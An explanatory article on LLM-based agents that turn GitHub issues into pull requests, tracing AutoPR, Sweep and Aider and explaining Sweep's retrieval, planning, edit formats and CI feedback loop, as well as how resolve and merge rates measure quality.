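# LLM agents that resolve GitHub issues by opening pull requests

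## What does it mean for an AI agent to turn an issue into a pull request?

GitHub is the world's largest website for storing and sharing program code. People report bugs or request new features by filing *issues* on a project's page. They propose changes to the code by opening *pull requests* (PRs), which others can discuss and then accept or reject. An issue-to-PR agent is a program that passes the text of an issue to a large language model, uses the model's output to change the project's code, and opens a pull request for a person to review. Hobbyists and start-ups built the first of these programs in 2023, and by 2026 such agents were a routine part of software work.

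### How people fix a small bug

Flask is a Python library for building websites. It lets a programmer group related pages of a site into a named "blueprint". Until April 2023, Flask accepted an empty name. Issue 5010 dealt with this, and according to *Changes*, Flask's changelog, creating a blueprint with an empty name raises a ValueError as of version 2.3.0. A ValueError is Python's standard error for an unacceptable value.

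Most projects handle a fix like this in much the same way. Any user can file the issue. A volunteer or a *maintainer* (someone with the authority to accept or refuse changes) then takes it on. That person starts a *branch*, a separate line of work within the *repository*, the folder that holds the project's files and their history. Volunteers usually lack permission to write to the repository, so they work in a *fork*, their own copy of it. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes forks as popular in open-source projects, while small teams and companies more often share one repository.

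On the branch, the contributor edits files and saves the edits as *commits*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines these as timestamped bundles of changes, each with a message and an author. The lines that the commits remove and add make up the *patch*, or diff. For the Flask bug, the copy of the source code at Supermodel Tools shows a check of two lines:

```
+ if not name:
+     raise ValueError("'name' may not be empty.")
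```

Debian's copy of Flask's test file also includes a short test that creates a blueprint with an empty name and passes only if Flask raises a ValueError.

The contributor now opens the pull request and describes the change. This triggers *continuous integration* (CI), the automatic builds, tests and style checks that run on each proposed change. A reviewer, often a maintainer, reads the diff and can comment on single lines, and the contributor responds with further commits. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, this process catches bugs before they reach the main branch, lets people improve the change together, and records what changed and why. Finally, someone merges the pull request into the project or closes it unmerged. Anyone with write access to the repository can merge it, according to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*.

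Besides the test results, the reviewer has to judge whether the new check is in the right place and whether it will break existing programs. Flask had refused names containing a dot since version 2.0.1, and the new lines sit directly above that older check and copy its form, as a maintainer would hope. However, a site that used a nameless blueprint without trouble will crash after the upgrade. Flask's maintainers included the change in version 2.3.0 but not in 2.2.4, a much smaller release from the same day. They may have been worried about breakage, though the changelog gives no reason.

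### The model and the program around it

A *large language model* is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one *token* at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The *prompt* is the text that goes into the model in a single call, and the *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in and produce in that call. The Flask issue and the file at fault are small, but whole repositories are often far too big for one prompt, so something has to pick out the relevant files.

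A language model can't turn an issue into a pull request alone, because it only produces text. Ordinary code has to open files, run tests and push branches for it. Programmers call that code the *scaffold*, which consists of the prompts, the tools, the order of steps and the checks around the model. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 studies, describes every system in the field as a model plus a scaffold that takes an issue and a repository and outputs a patch. The survey identifies up to five jobs in between: preparing the repository, locating the code to change, writing the fix, checking it, and choosing among candidate patches.

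They also note that the agent isn't given a test that triggers the bug, a difficulty the finished Flask fix hides. Older research on automatic bug repair generally started from such a test. But a contributor normally writes the test along with the fix, so the agent starts with only a complaint in ordinary English, which may be vague or mistaken about the cause.

Jiang and colleagues call a system a pipeline if its designers fixed the order of steps in advance and the model fills in each one, and an agent if the model chooses each action based on the result of the previous one. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), another survey, makes the same distinction between rigid workflows and dynamic agents. In everyday usage, "agent" can mean either. Sweep, one of the early tools, was called an agent, although its founders described it as working "in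 a linear manner" when Tizkova (2023) interviewed them for *Sweep Founders Share Learnings from Building an AI Coding Assistant*. The term "issue-to-PR agent" also covers both designs.

### Where a person first sees the code

Programmers used other AI tools before these agents and still do. Sweep's GitHub page, *Bug Reports & Feature Requests ⟶ Code Changes*, contrasted the product with Copilot, which at the time completed code inside the editor, and ChatGPT, into which users had to paste their files. Editors have since added an "agent mode", which edits several files while the developer is at the computer.

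| Tool | Input | Output | When a person first sees the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The code around the cursor | The next few words or lines | At once, while typing |
| Chat assistant | A question, often with pasted code | An answer with code to copy | In the chat, before it enters any file |
| Agent mode in an editor | An instruction and the open project | Edits to the developer's files | In the editor, usually before a commit |
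| Issue-to-PR agent | An issue and the repository | A branch and a pull request | In the pull request, once a draft exists |

GitHub's Copilot coding agent, launched in May 2025, is a typical case of the last row. A developer assigns an issue to Copilot. According to GitHub's launch notice (2025), the agent then starts a virtual machine (a temporary computer in the cloud), copies the repository onto it, searches the code and pushes commits to a draft pull request, which nobody can merge yet. Before it pushes, it runs the project's tests and its linter, a program that checks style. When it has finished, it tags the developer for review, and it responds to comments with new commits. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a reviewer objected to something in Copilot's patch, and Copilot changed it and replied. The paper adds that some other agents could not yet handle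 review comments.

By default, the Copilot agent can write only to branches that it created, and CI workflows don't run on its code until a person approves them. The developer who requested the pull request can't approve it, so in a project that requires reviews, a second person has to read the code. A bad pull request may therefore take up the time of someone who never asked for it, whereas a bad suggestion from an older autocomplete tool takes only a second or two of the user's own time.

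### From AutoPR to routine use

AutoPR was the first tool of this kind, as far as its author, irgolic, knows. On the project's page, *AutoPR*, irgolic dates the idea to March 2023, just after OpenAI released an API for ChatGPT's model, and says the tool "worked about 20% of the time", a figure that is recalled rather than measured. irgolic archived the repository on 5 March 2026, so it is now read-only.

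A start-up founded by William Zeng and Kevin Lu followed with Sweep in the summer of 2023. Tizkova reported that it was producing about 100 pull requests a day by 1 September. The founders later replaced it with an assistant for JetBrains code editors. In the announcement, Zeng wrote that Sweep had not reached "the level of reliability and usability we aimed for" and that they had decided to change course the previous December, probably December 2024. The old repository now carries the JetBrains product's description, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the repository's last code update as 27 February 2025.

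In October 2023, researchers released SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 past issues from 12 projects. Systems such as SWE-agent and OpenHands followed in 2024 and let a model search a repository, run commands and react to the results. Jiang and colleagues count 35 papers on such systems in 2024 and 122 in 2025.

Large companies entered the field in 2025. OpenAI announced its Codex agent in May, and GitHub announced its Copilot coding agent a week later (Neowin, *Microsoft takes on OpenAI Codex with the new GitHub Copilot coding agent*, 2025). By 1 August, Li and colleagues had collected 932,791 pull requests from five agents (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) across 116,211 repositories.

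Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of GitHub's pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September, when they drafted 110 million. These figures come from GitHub's yearly report on its platform, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). GitHub attributed the growth to better models, better agent tools and more use of cloud machines, without singling out any of them. GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so the true share is, if anything, higher, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Willison wrote in 2026 that most changes to his own projects now reach him as pull requests from Claude Code or Codex.

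Many of these pull requests never had an issue behind them, because a developer can also type an instruction and ask for a pull request. Li and colleagues examined 33,596 agent pull requests from projects with over 100 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) and recorded 4,923 links to issues, so at most about 15% had a recorded issue. The real share may well be larger, because some developers don't link the issue. Still, figures on "agent pull requests" describe a wider group than issue-to-PR work.

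### Tests passed, pull requests merged, time well spent

The Octoverse figures count activity but, as EconoTimes notes, don't measure quality. People measure quality in at least three ways, and a pull request can do well on one measure and badly on another.

The easiest way to judge a patch is to check whether it passes the tests. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench do this and report a *resolve rate*, the share of issues for which the agent's patch passes all the required tests. No person has to look at the code, so researchers can score thousands of patches. But a faulty patch can pass if the tests don't check for the fault. Flask's test for empty names, for example, checks only the type of error. A patch that raised a ValueError with an unrelated message would pass, and so would one that also rejected some valid names, as long as no test used them.

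A *merge rate* is the share of pull requests that maintainers accept. Its advantage is that it reflects human judgement, but maintainers judge more than correctness. They may turn down a sound patch because someone else has already fixed the bug, or because the project doesn't want the change. They may also merge a faulty patch, or rewrite half of it first. The rate also depends heavily on who asked for the work. Willison merges agents' pull requests that he commissioned himself, for code he knows well. Jannis Leidel had a very different experience at Jazzband, a collective of Python projects that gave every member write access. In a passage that Willison quotes from the March 2026 announcement of Jazzband's closure, Leidel blamed a flood of AI-generated spam and wrote that only 1 in 10 AI-generated pull requests meets project standards. The passage gives no source for that figure, so it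 is better evidence of one maintainer's frustration than of a general rate.

A pull request can be merged and still not have been worth the reviewer's time. A maintainer who knows Flask could write the two-line check in a few minutes. If an agent's version needs three rounds of comments, the maintainer would have been better off without it. On the other hand, a pull request that is closed without being merged may have shown someone where the bug was. Rojas reports that agent-started pull requests are more likely to touch more than one file (about 87%, against 79% of the rest). Earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite found that pull requests involving ChatGPT took longer to close and needed heavier review, but developers were using ChatGPT for larger and more complex changes, which would take longer anyway.

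This last measure is also the hardest to obtain, because GitHub doesn't record how many minutes a reviewer spent. Researchers can count comments, rounds of review and days until the merge, but these are only rough substitutes. For example, reviewers may have spent only a few minutes on a pull request that was open for three days.

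## How did the first GPT-4 tools get from issue text to a pull request?

AutoPR was a GitHub Action, a script that GitHub runs when something happens in a repository. To request a fix, a developer added a label containing "AutoPR" to an issue. This started the script, which had OpenAI's model plan a fix and write the code. The script then pushed the code to a new branch and opened a pull request.

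In the two examples on an early version of its project page, AutoPR replaced one tokenizer (a program that splits text into tokens) with another in an existing repository and wrote three programming puzzles for job interviews in an empty one. According to the page, AutoPR sometimes duplicated lines or called functions that didn't exist. It couldn't yet search a repository by meaning or revise a pull request in response to comments, but both features were planned.

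irgolic's estimate that AutoPR worked about 20% of the time comes with the remark that most demos of the period did about as well. irgolic doesn't say what counted as working. It could mean that the tool opened a pull request without crashing, or that the fix was good enough to merge, and those are very different standards. The tool didn't keep this job for long in any case. According to Ecosyste.ms, AutoPR generated pull requests from issues only until version 0.1.2. Later versions did other things, such as writing summaries of a project's folders.

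### Replies that a program can read

In the spring of 2023, it was hard to get a model to reply in a form that a script could use. The script has to separate file names from code in the reply. If the model starts with a friendly remark or leaves out a bracket, the script may be unable to read any of it.

In Latent Space's *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*, a podcast interview from May 2023, Shreya Rajpal said that when she was building her own applications in late 2022, she could control the model's output only through the prompt. Adding capital letters and exclamation marks helped only to a limited extent, and a prompt that worked could stop working when the provider updated the model. She also found that the same input could produce different outputs even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words.

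Rajpal wrote a Python package called Guardrails to deal with this, and irgolic built AutoPR on it. The developer first writes a schema listing the fields the reply must contain, their types and any further conditions. Guardrails adds the schema to the prompt and checks the reply against it. If a check fails, Guardrails can send the model a new request, which names the failed check, according to Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL*.

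The example on Guardrails' project page prompts a model to explain a bank run in a tweet and supply a link for further reading. Guardrails prompts the model again if the explanation isn't 200 to 280 characters long, and drops the link if it doesn't open. A tool like AutoPR would instead need fields such as a file path and the new code.

irgolic says that Guardrails inspired the weekend of coding in which AutoPR began, and that this was before "grammar-powered" generation. That newer method restricts the model to tokens that keep the reply valid, so the model can't break the format in the first place.

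A schema doesn't prevent AutoPR's two listed faults, though, because a reply with a duplicated line or a call to a missing function can still have every field in the right place. Stricter checks were possible in principle, and Rajpal had just released one for database queries. It ran the model's query in a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) and sent any errors back to the model. But a database query is short and needs only a database to run, while the code in a pull request usually needs a working copy of the whole project.

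### Finding the right code

The model also needs the contents of the repository, and the simplest way to provide them is to paste every file into the prompt. *Moby's cool app*, a hobbyist's notes from April 2023, describes a plan for this. The prompt contains the name and contents of every file, then the title and text of the issue, then the exact format for the reply. A script replaces the old files with the ones in the reply, pushes a branch and opens a pull request. Each review comment triggers another prompt. GPT-4 followed the format when the hobbyist tried it, but the test project had only two files, an empty program and a blank web page. The hobbyist worried that the method would struggle with large apps.

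A large repository would not fit in GPT-4's context window. Lu (2023), in *Sweep's Core Algorithm*, puts 600 lines of code at about 15,000 tokens, or 25 tokens a line. At that rate, the largest version of GPT-4 at the time, with a context window of about 32,000 tokens, could hold around 1,300 lines, with no room left for a reply. Sweep's founders had already handled repositories of more than 4,000 files.

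Sweep therefore searched the repository first and put only the most relevant pieces of code in the prompt. This search is called *retrieval*, and combining it with a model is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. In August 2023, Lu, one of the two founders, explained the whole process using an issue from Sweep's own repository. Some of Sweep's Python code saved files in `/tmp`, the standard folder for temporary files on Linux and macOS. Windows has no `/tmp` folder, so the code failed there. The issue's title was "Use os agnostic temp directory for windows", where "os agnostic" means working on any operating system.

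This issue was easy in one respect, because its title stated the fix. Many users would have reported only that the app crashed on their laptop. Sweep's documentation told users to include enough detail in issues for a junior engineer to find the right files.

A user started Sweep by beginning the title of a new issue with "Sweep:" or by adding a "Sweep" label to an existing one. At this point Sweep had the repository's name and description, the user's name and the text of the issue, but no code.

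Before searching a repository, Sweep cut its files into short chunks. *Chunking 2M+ files a day for Code Search using Syntax Trees* (Lu, 2023) explains why searching whole files doesn't work. If only 20 lines of a 400-line file are relevant to the search, even a perfect search would count the file as a 5% match. If the file is cut into 20-line chunks, one chunk can match completely.

Splitting a file every 20 lines can separate a function's name from its contents, and then neither half makes much sense. Sweep used a parser, a program that works out the structure of code, to build a tree for each file showing which lines belong to which function and which functions belong to which class. It then grouped neighbouring parts of the tree into a chunk until the next part would have pushed the chunk over 1,500 characters (about 40 lines). If a single part was too big, such as a long class, Sweep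 divided it in the same way. In the 0.1% of cases where no parser could read the file, it used chunks of 40 lines that overlapped by 15.

Lu admits that chunking can separate a function from something it depends on hundreds of lines further up, such as the first line of its class.

Sweep searched the chunks by meaning, using an embedding model. This is a small neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Sweep stored the list for every chunk. When an issue came in, it converted the title and description too and retrieved the 100 chunks with the most similar lists. A chunk about temporary folders can match the Windows issue this way even if it doesn't contain the word "Windows".

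The stored numbers have to match the current code, because a model given last week's version of a function may call it incorrectly. *Code Search Infra for an AI junior developer* (Zeng, 2023) describes how Sweep computed a fingerprint of each piece of code and converted to numbers only the pieces with a new fingerprint. After a typical merge, that might be 1% of the repository, and the update took a second or two.

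Sweep then re-ranked the 100 chunks and kept four. Similarity alone was a poor guide to relevance. *Building a Code Search Engine for an AI-powered Junior Developer* (Zeng, 2023) illustrates this with two chunks of Sweep's own code, one from an abandoned test and the other from the core logic for handling issues. Both mention issues, repositories and usernames, and the abandoned test scored slightly higher, at 0.65 against 0.63.

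Zeng's solution was to add a score for the quality of the file:

```
quality = length score × (number of commits + 1)
          / (hours since the last change + 1)
```

The length score is the number of lines divided by 20, capped at 10, so lines beyond 200 add nothing. Sweep first divided each file's quality score by the highest one and added the result to the file's similarity score, but the same irrelevant files kept appearing. Zeng then ranked the files by quality and gave them bonuses ranging from 0.25 for the best to 0 for the worst. If the core file ranked best and the old test worst, the core file would score 0.88 and the old test 0.65.

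The formula strongly favours recent changes. If two files are equally long, one with 10 commits that changed an hour ago scores 11/2 = 5.5 before multiplying by the length score, while one with 200 commits that last changed 30 days ago scores 201/721, or about 0.28. In the August account, Lu mentions only commits and recency, reasoning that files with recent and frequent changes are likely to change again. This is sensible for new features, which people tend to add where they are already working, but less helpful for a years-old bug in a file that nobody edits.

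Sweep merged selected chunks that were next to each other in a file. It then added 25 lines on each side, so lines 25 to 75 became lines 0 to 100. This restored some of the context lost when the files were split into chunks. Four separate 40-line chunks, each with 50 extra lines, come to about 360 lines of code. Sweep also added any files that the issue mentioned by name.

Finally, Sweep made a repository tree, an outline of the part of the repository around the 10 best-ranked files. It listed folders and files, and for some files the names of their classes, functions and variables, but none of the code inside them. The model could use the tree to refer to a function that wasn't among the snippets, though it had to guess from the name what the function did.

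Sweep also read any public web page linked in the issue. It kept searchable copies of the documentation for some popular libraries and updated them daily, because GPT-4's training data ended before many of the latest versions came out.

### From the plan to the edit

Sweep first asked GPT-4 for the root cause, which in the example is that `/tmp` doesn't exist on Windows. It then asked for a plan in ordinary English, using *chain-of-thought prompting*, which has the model write out its reasoning before answering. The plan here was to replace every occurrence of `/tmp` with a call to `tempfile`, Python's standard module for temporary files.

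GPT-4 then had to list the files to modify and the files to create, with an instruction for each one. For the Windows issue, an entry would look roughly like this:

```
<modify_file>
* sweepai/app/ui.py: replace "/tmp" with tempfile.gettempdir()
</modify_file>
```

Sweep checked the model's list of files to modify or create against the repository. If a file marked "modify" didn't exist, Sweep changed the label to "create", and if a file marked "create" already existed, Sweep changed it to "modify". This prevented crashes but could make a small error worse. Lu mentions that the model sometimes listed `NavBar.tsx` as a file to modify when the real file was `Navbar.tsx`. Sweep would then have created a second navigation bar and left the faulty one unchanged. Lu suggested accepting near matches in the future.

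Next, Sweep worked through the list. Writing new files was fairly easy, but Lu calls changing an existing file "drastically more complex". To do this, GPT-4 first wrote a short plan, then described each place to change (for example, the function `get_repo()` in `ui.py`), and finally wrote pairs of old and new text, which Sweep used for a search-and-replace. If a file was longer than 1,000 lines, the model received 600 lines at a time.

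Sweep switched to the 32,000-token version of GPT-4 in July. According to Lu's *GPT 32k, Open-source, DeepLake, GPT Functions Search and more!* (2023), pull requests then took 5–10 minutes instead of 2–3, but GPT-4 followed instructions and formats much more reliably, and users saw fewer error messages.

### Checking the result

Once the code was written, GPT-4 reviewed it. The prompt contained the diff and the pull request summary, and the model had to check that nothing was clearly broken. If something was, Sweep posted a comment on its own pull request listing what to change, then ran the process again. It did this at most three times.

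A second check came from the project's own CI, which runs on GitHub Actions in many projects. Sweep's founders added this check in July because whenever Sweep changed more than 10 lines, they had to download the code and test it themselves, "defeating the purpose of Sweep" (Lu, 2023, *Letting an AI run GitHub Actions*). The code often contained undefined variables or syntax errors, which are hard to spot by reading. Tests, type-checkers and linters find many of them automatically.

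CI logs were difficult to use because they can run to hundreds of lines, most of them about setting up the machine, while the error takes up only a few dozen. In Lu's example, removing timestamps cut a log from about 11,000 tokens to 6,000, and removing download progress lines cut it to 2,866. Sweep then sent the rest to GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, and told it to copy out the lines about the error and name the command that had failed. Sweep posted the result as a short comment on the pull request and then treated it like a bug report from a user.

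Lu's team found that GPT-3.5 should only copy the errors from the logs. When it explained them in its own words, GPT-4 did worse, which Lu attributes to GPT-4's training data containing more raw logs than descriptions of logs. Results were worse still when GPT-3.5 suggested fixes, because it hadn't been given the diff. In one test, a linter wrongly complained about correct machine-learning code. GPT-3.5 would suggest an addition that broke the program, and GPT-4 tended to follow such suggestions. Without a suggestion, Sweep would add a comment telling the linter to ignore the line, which was right in this case but would hide the error if the linter were correct.

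To end the loop, Sweep code that Lu printed in the post on chunking gave up after the same errors came back three times in a row. It also ignored CI results on pull requests with more than 20 commits.

The user made the last check by commenting on the pull request. After a general comment, Sweep ran the whole process again, starting with the search, and the search results always included the files it had already changed. After a comment on a particular line of code, Sweep skipped the search and the plan and edited only the file containing that line. This was quicker, but Sweep couldn't fix a problem that involved a second file.

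One issue could thus lead to a dozen or more requests to a model, and each had a different prompt:

| Stage | What the prompt contains | What the model returns for the Windows issue |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Repository name, username and issue text; the selected snippets; the repository tree; text from links and documentation | The cause (no `/tmp` on Windows), a plan, and a list of files with instructions |
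| Editing | The code of one file, or 600 lines of it, and what to change | The places where `/tmp` occurs, then pairs of old and new text |
| Self-review | The diff and the summary of the pull request | Approval, or a list of things to change |
| Reading a CI log (GPT-3.5) | The shortened log | The lines about the error and the command that failed |
| Repair after CI or a general comment | The error lines or the comment; new search results; the files already changed | A new plan, followed by new edits |

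### What a fixed order of steps gives up

The plan in the example was to replace *all* occurrences of `/tmp`, but the model had seen only a few snippets. If `/tmp` also occurred in a file outside those snippets, Sweep would have opened a pull request that fixed the error in some places and left it in others. A programmer would avoid this by searching the repository for the exact text `/tmp`, which takes seconds and finds every occurrence. Searching by meaning is useful when nobody knows which words to look for, but it returns only the best few matches.

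In a strict pipeline, later steps can't use a file that the search missed. Sweep was slightly more flexible. In July, Lu announced that GPT-4 could now decide during the search whether to run more queries, though the August account of the pipeline doesn't mention this. A user could also start a new search by naming the missing file in a comment, but they had to know which file was missing, and finding it is often most of the work of fixing a bug. While editing, the model couldn't look anything up, even if the code called a function whose definition it hadn't been given.

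Sweep also never reproduced the bug. A programmer would normally start the app on a Windows computer, see the error, make the change and check that the error has gone. Sweep inferred the cause from the issue text and some code. The CI run came afterwards and could only run checks the project already had.

Those checks might well have been useless for the Windows issue. The one log Lu prints is from a different Sweep repository, where the job ran on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. If the tests for the main repository also ran on Linux, which has a `/tmp` folder, they would have passed before the fix, after it, and even if Sweep had missed half of the occurrences.

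Lu's account of the example shows how much this matters, probably unintentionally, because it contains three different versions of the fix. The pull request title has `tempfile.TempDirectory()`, the plan has `tempfile.TemporaryDirectory()`, and the edit has `tempfile.gettempdir()`. Python has no `TempDirectory`, so the first would crash. The second creates a new folder and deletes it after use, so a file saved by one part of the program may be gone when another part needs it. Only the third returns the path of the existing temporary folder, which is what a replacement for `/tmp` should do. Lu may just have been writing loosely, but all three look reasonable to a reader, and a self-review consists only of reading. A linter or a test might catch the first version, but noticing the problem with the second would probably require running the program, which later agents could do themselves.

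Errors also add up in a sequence like this, because each step relies on the result of the previous one. Suppose, for illustration, that the search, the plan, the choice of files and the edit each go right 80% of the time, independently of each other. All four then go right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the tool fails on most issues even though each step usually works. The self-review and the CI run were meant to catch some of these failures, but they were better at catching broken code than at catching a sound edit to the wrong file.

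### Why the founders preferred it

Sweep's founders knew that they were restricting the model. They told Tizkova in September 2023 that, because the steps always ran in the same order, it was "usually easy to determine what caused the issue". They had spent two hours building a tool that displayed the whole conversation between Sweep and the model. If a user reported a problem and gave permission, the founders could read the conversation, find the step that had gone wrong, fix it and run the issue again. They also saw no need to be able to interrupt a run, since it was simplest to start over when something broke.

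In an interview with Latent Space, Rajpal called agents that set their own goals fascinating but "unruly". She wanted to break their work into smaller tasks and check the result of each one, but she thought nobody could define a correct result in advance if the model made up the tasks as it went along. Sweep's founders could define at least the form of the result in advance. For example, they knew that the planning step had to produce a list of files, so they could write a few lines of code to check whether those files existed.

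Restarting mainly benefited Sweep's maintainers. It took them little effort, but the user had to wait another 5 to 10 minutes and then review the pull request again. It also helped only if something had changed since the last run, such as the prompt, Sweep's code or the wording of the issue. Otherwise the search would pick the same four snippets.

The founders also told Tizkova that about 20% of failures came from the prompts and 80% from "all kinds of other issues". They added that a failure often had several causes, so the split is only rough. In a prompt failure, for example, the model misunderstood the task from the start or replied in the wrong format, and a small change to the wording could fix it.

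They didn't break down the other 80%, but their blog posts from that summer suggest some of the causes. One was irrelevant search results. Others had nothing to do with the model. GitHub allowed about 5,000 requests an hour, and a user with a large repository could exceed that by trying Sweep twice. The parser for TSX, a file type many of Sweep's users worked with, sometimes froze when it couldn't read a file.

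None of this shows how often Sweep failed. Users contacted the founders with a problem about once a day, when Sweep was opening about 100 pull requests a day, but the failure rate was probably higher than 1%. Users could close a bad pull request without reporting it, and most probably did. The founders also found that some early users were trying out AI agents for fun, so they limited each user to five GPT-4 requests a month, with GPT-3.5 for the rest, hoping that people would save the GPT-4 requests for real work. The limit presumably also saved money, since the 32,000-token model was more expensive.

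## Why was it hard for GPT-4 to edit an existing file?

In 2023, GPT-4 could write a small program from scratch, but Sweep's founders couldn't get it to reliably add log messages (lines of text that show what a program is doing) to a 200-line Flask server. Adding log messages is much easier for a person than writing a program, and it is closer to what most issues ask for. In September, *Why getting GPT-4 to modify files is hard* (Lu, 2023) explained what went wrong with each of the five methods Sweep had tried.

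Each method used a different *edit format*, the notation a model uses to write a change so that a program can apply it to a file. Users often complained that ChatGPT could do a task that Sweep couldn't, but a person using ChatGPT can copy the new lines into the right place and ignore any mess around them, whereas Sweep had to do both with fixed rules.

### Rewriting the whole file

Sweep began by having GPT-4 write out the entire file with the change included. In files of more than about 50 lines, GPT-4 tended to stop copying at some point and write a comment such as `# Rest of the code`. Lu illustrates this with a small Flask server for a to-do list, though GPT-4 only made such mistakes in longer files. If the task was to log every request, a function might come back like this:

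```
def create_task():
    print("Creating task")
    # Rest of create_task
```

A person knows what the comment means, but a script that saves this reply deletes the code inside the function. GPT-4 also dropped or added comments when copying code, and it changed the indentation, which can change what Python code does.

The context window also limited the length of file GPT-4 could rewrite. Each line appears twice, once in the prompt and once in the reply, so at Lu's rate of 25 tokens a line, it uses 50 tokens. A 32,000-token window can hold a file of at most 640 lines, and that leaves no room for the issue, the instructions or code from other files. Every 1,000 tokens of these lowers the limit by 20 lines. With the 8,000-token version of GPT-4, the limit is 160 lines, so even the 200-line server would have been too long.

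These limits are rough because Sweep's own figures are inconsistent. Its documentation equates 60,000 characters with about 10,000 tokens. Sweep's chunks had about 40 lines to 1,500 characters, so that works out to only about 6 tokens a line. The true average is probably in between.

Sweep's second method still had GPT-4 rewrite the file, then tried to repair the result by comparing the old and new versions with `difflib`, a standard Python module. Where GPT-4 had replaced code with a comment containing "rest" or "remaining", Sweep put the old code back. This worked for the logging example, but GPT-4 also wrote comments like "More unit tests here", or just "...", which the check missed.

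Better wording checks couldn't solve the problem in another of Lu's examples, in which GPT-4 adds a function called `delete_task`. It writes the top of the file, then `# Rest of code...`, then the new function. The new function resembles the existing `update_task`, so `difflib` treats it as an edited version of that function. Sweep then restores some sample data at the top of the file but deletes all four existing functions. Lu says this caused Sweep to randomly delete huge sections of code in its first few weeks. A cleverer comparison wouldn't have helped much, because nothing in the reply shows whether GPT-4 meant to add a function or replace one.

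### Giving line numbers

The third method was to have GPT-4 name the lines to replace:

```
<update_lines start="31" end="31">
(the new function)
</update_lines>
```

Sweep replaced everything from the start line up to, but not including, the end line, so this example inserts code at line 31 without removing any. The prompt showed a number next to every line, so GPT-4 only had to copy the right ones, but it still got them wrong. In one of Lu's examples, the line `tasks = [` appears twice, which stops the program from starting. In another, the edit removes the `return` line at the end of `update_task`. This error is harder to notice because the server starts normally and fails only when someone updates a task.

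Sweep tried deleting duplicated lines automatically, but this sometimes removed lines that were meant to appear twice, and it couldn't restore missing ones. It also tried sending the result to GPT-3.5 for repair, but GPT-3.5 made its own copying errors and occasionally wrote "# Rest of code", the problem Sweep had started with. In another variant, GPT-4 wrote out the new file but gave line numbers for the parts that Sweep should copy from the old one, and it miscounted those lines too.

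### Quoting the old code

Around this time, the founders found a blog post by the creator of Aider, a similar tool that runs on the programmer's own computer. Aider had GPT-4 write a block of existing code followed by its replacement, then searched the file for the first block and swapped in the second. Sweep adopted this as its fourth method, and it worked far better than the previous three. It also used fewer tokens than rewriting the whole file. To add a log line to a five-line function, GPT-4 writes 11 lines, or about 275 tokens at Lu's rate, compared with 5,000 for rewriting a 200-line file.

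Lu's main explanation is that models are much better at copying code than at picking the right line numbers. He adds that the old code sits just above the new code, where GPT-4 can refer to it, and that the format looks like the markers Git uses for conflicting changes, which were probably in the training data. These are guesses, but later experiments support the first one.

The method still had problems. If the old block occurred more than once in the file, Sweep changed the first occurrence by default. In medium-sized files, GPT-4 also frequently copied the old code incorrectly.

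Lu describes this copying error precisely. Let S be the code in the file and R the change that GPT-4 is supposed to make, so that the correct result is R(S). GPT-4 doesn't reproduce S exactly but writes something slightly different, S′, and then applies the change to that. The result is that R(S′) replaces S. In Lu's example, the task is again to add a log line:

```
S       in the file              def create_task():
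S'      GPT-4's copy             def start_task():
R(S')   GPT-4's replacement      def start_task():
                                     print("Started task!")
R(S)    the correct edit         def create_task():
                                     print("Started task!")
```

An exact search for S′ would have found nothing, and the edit would have failed. But Sweep accepted approximate matches because GPT-4 often left out comments when it copied code. Sweep therefore found `create_task` and replaced it with `start_task`. This added the requested log line but also renamed the function, which would break any code that used the old name.

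Sweep's fifth method splits the edit into two calls. In the first, GPT-4 only copies out the code it wants to change, and may skip parts of it with "...". Sweep looks for the closest match in the file and discards the request if the similarity is below 50%. In the second call, Sweep shows GPT-4 the real code and has it make the change. Sweep uses GPT-4's copy, S′, only to find S, so the wrong name never gets into the file.

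Lu's claim that this guarantees no unintended edits is too strong. GPT-4 still has to copy the function in the second call, though that is now only a few lines. An approximate search can also find the wrong function, especially in a file like this one, where several functions share lines. Part of the error even remains in Lu's example, where the log line in `create_task` still reads "Started task!".

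Long files remained difficult. If a file had more than 600 lines, Sweep showed it to GPT-4 in blocks of 400 lines, one at a time, and a block could end in the middle of a function. Sometimes GPT-4 changed none of the blocks, or changed several. For Python, Sweep had started letting GPT-4 choose a class or function to edit during planning, so that the model didn't have to go through the whole file.

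### Aider's test of lazy coding

Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* later measured the "# Rest of the code" habit, which programmers call lazy coding, on 89 tasks from nine popular Python projects. A script found long methods (functions that belong to a class) that don't use anything from their class. In each task, the model had to move one of these methods out of its class and update the calls to it, which takes little thought but a lot of accurate copying.

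The developer compared Aider's search-and-replace blocks with *unified diffs*, the format Git prints, which puts a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. A unified diff normally gives line numbers at the top of each block. The developer had GPT-4 leave these out because it was "terrible" with line numbers. Aider instead searched for the old lines and replaced them with the new ones. The developer also encouraged GPT-4 to replace whole functions, even for a small change.

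GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, passed 20% of the tasks with search-and-replace blocks and 61% with unified diffs. The number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4. The older GPT-4 from June rose from 26% to 59%, and it couldn't have scored above 72% because the remaining files were too long for its context window. The developer also told the model that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000, a popular trick at the time, but this lowered the scores.

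According to Aider's developer, the model writes a diff more strictly than it would write for a person because a diff looks like input for a program. That may be true, but laziness explains at most about a third of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from about 18 passes to about 54, since only 12 tasks had lazy output. Many of the other failures were probably edits that Aider couldn't apply, or applied in the wrong place. Such errors depended heavily on the program around the model. When the developer turned off Aider's tolerant matching on an older set of exercises, editing errors rose ninefold. Removing the instruction to replace whole functions raised them by 30–50%.

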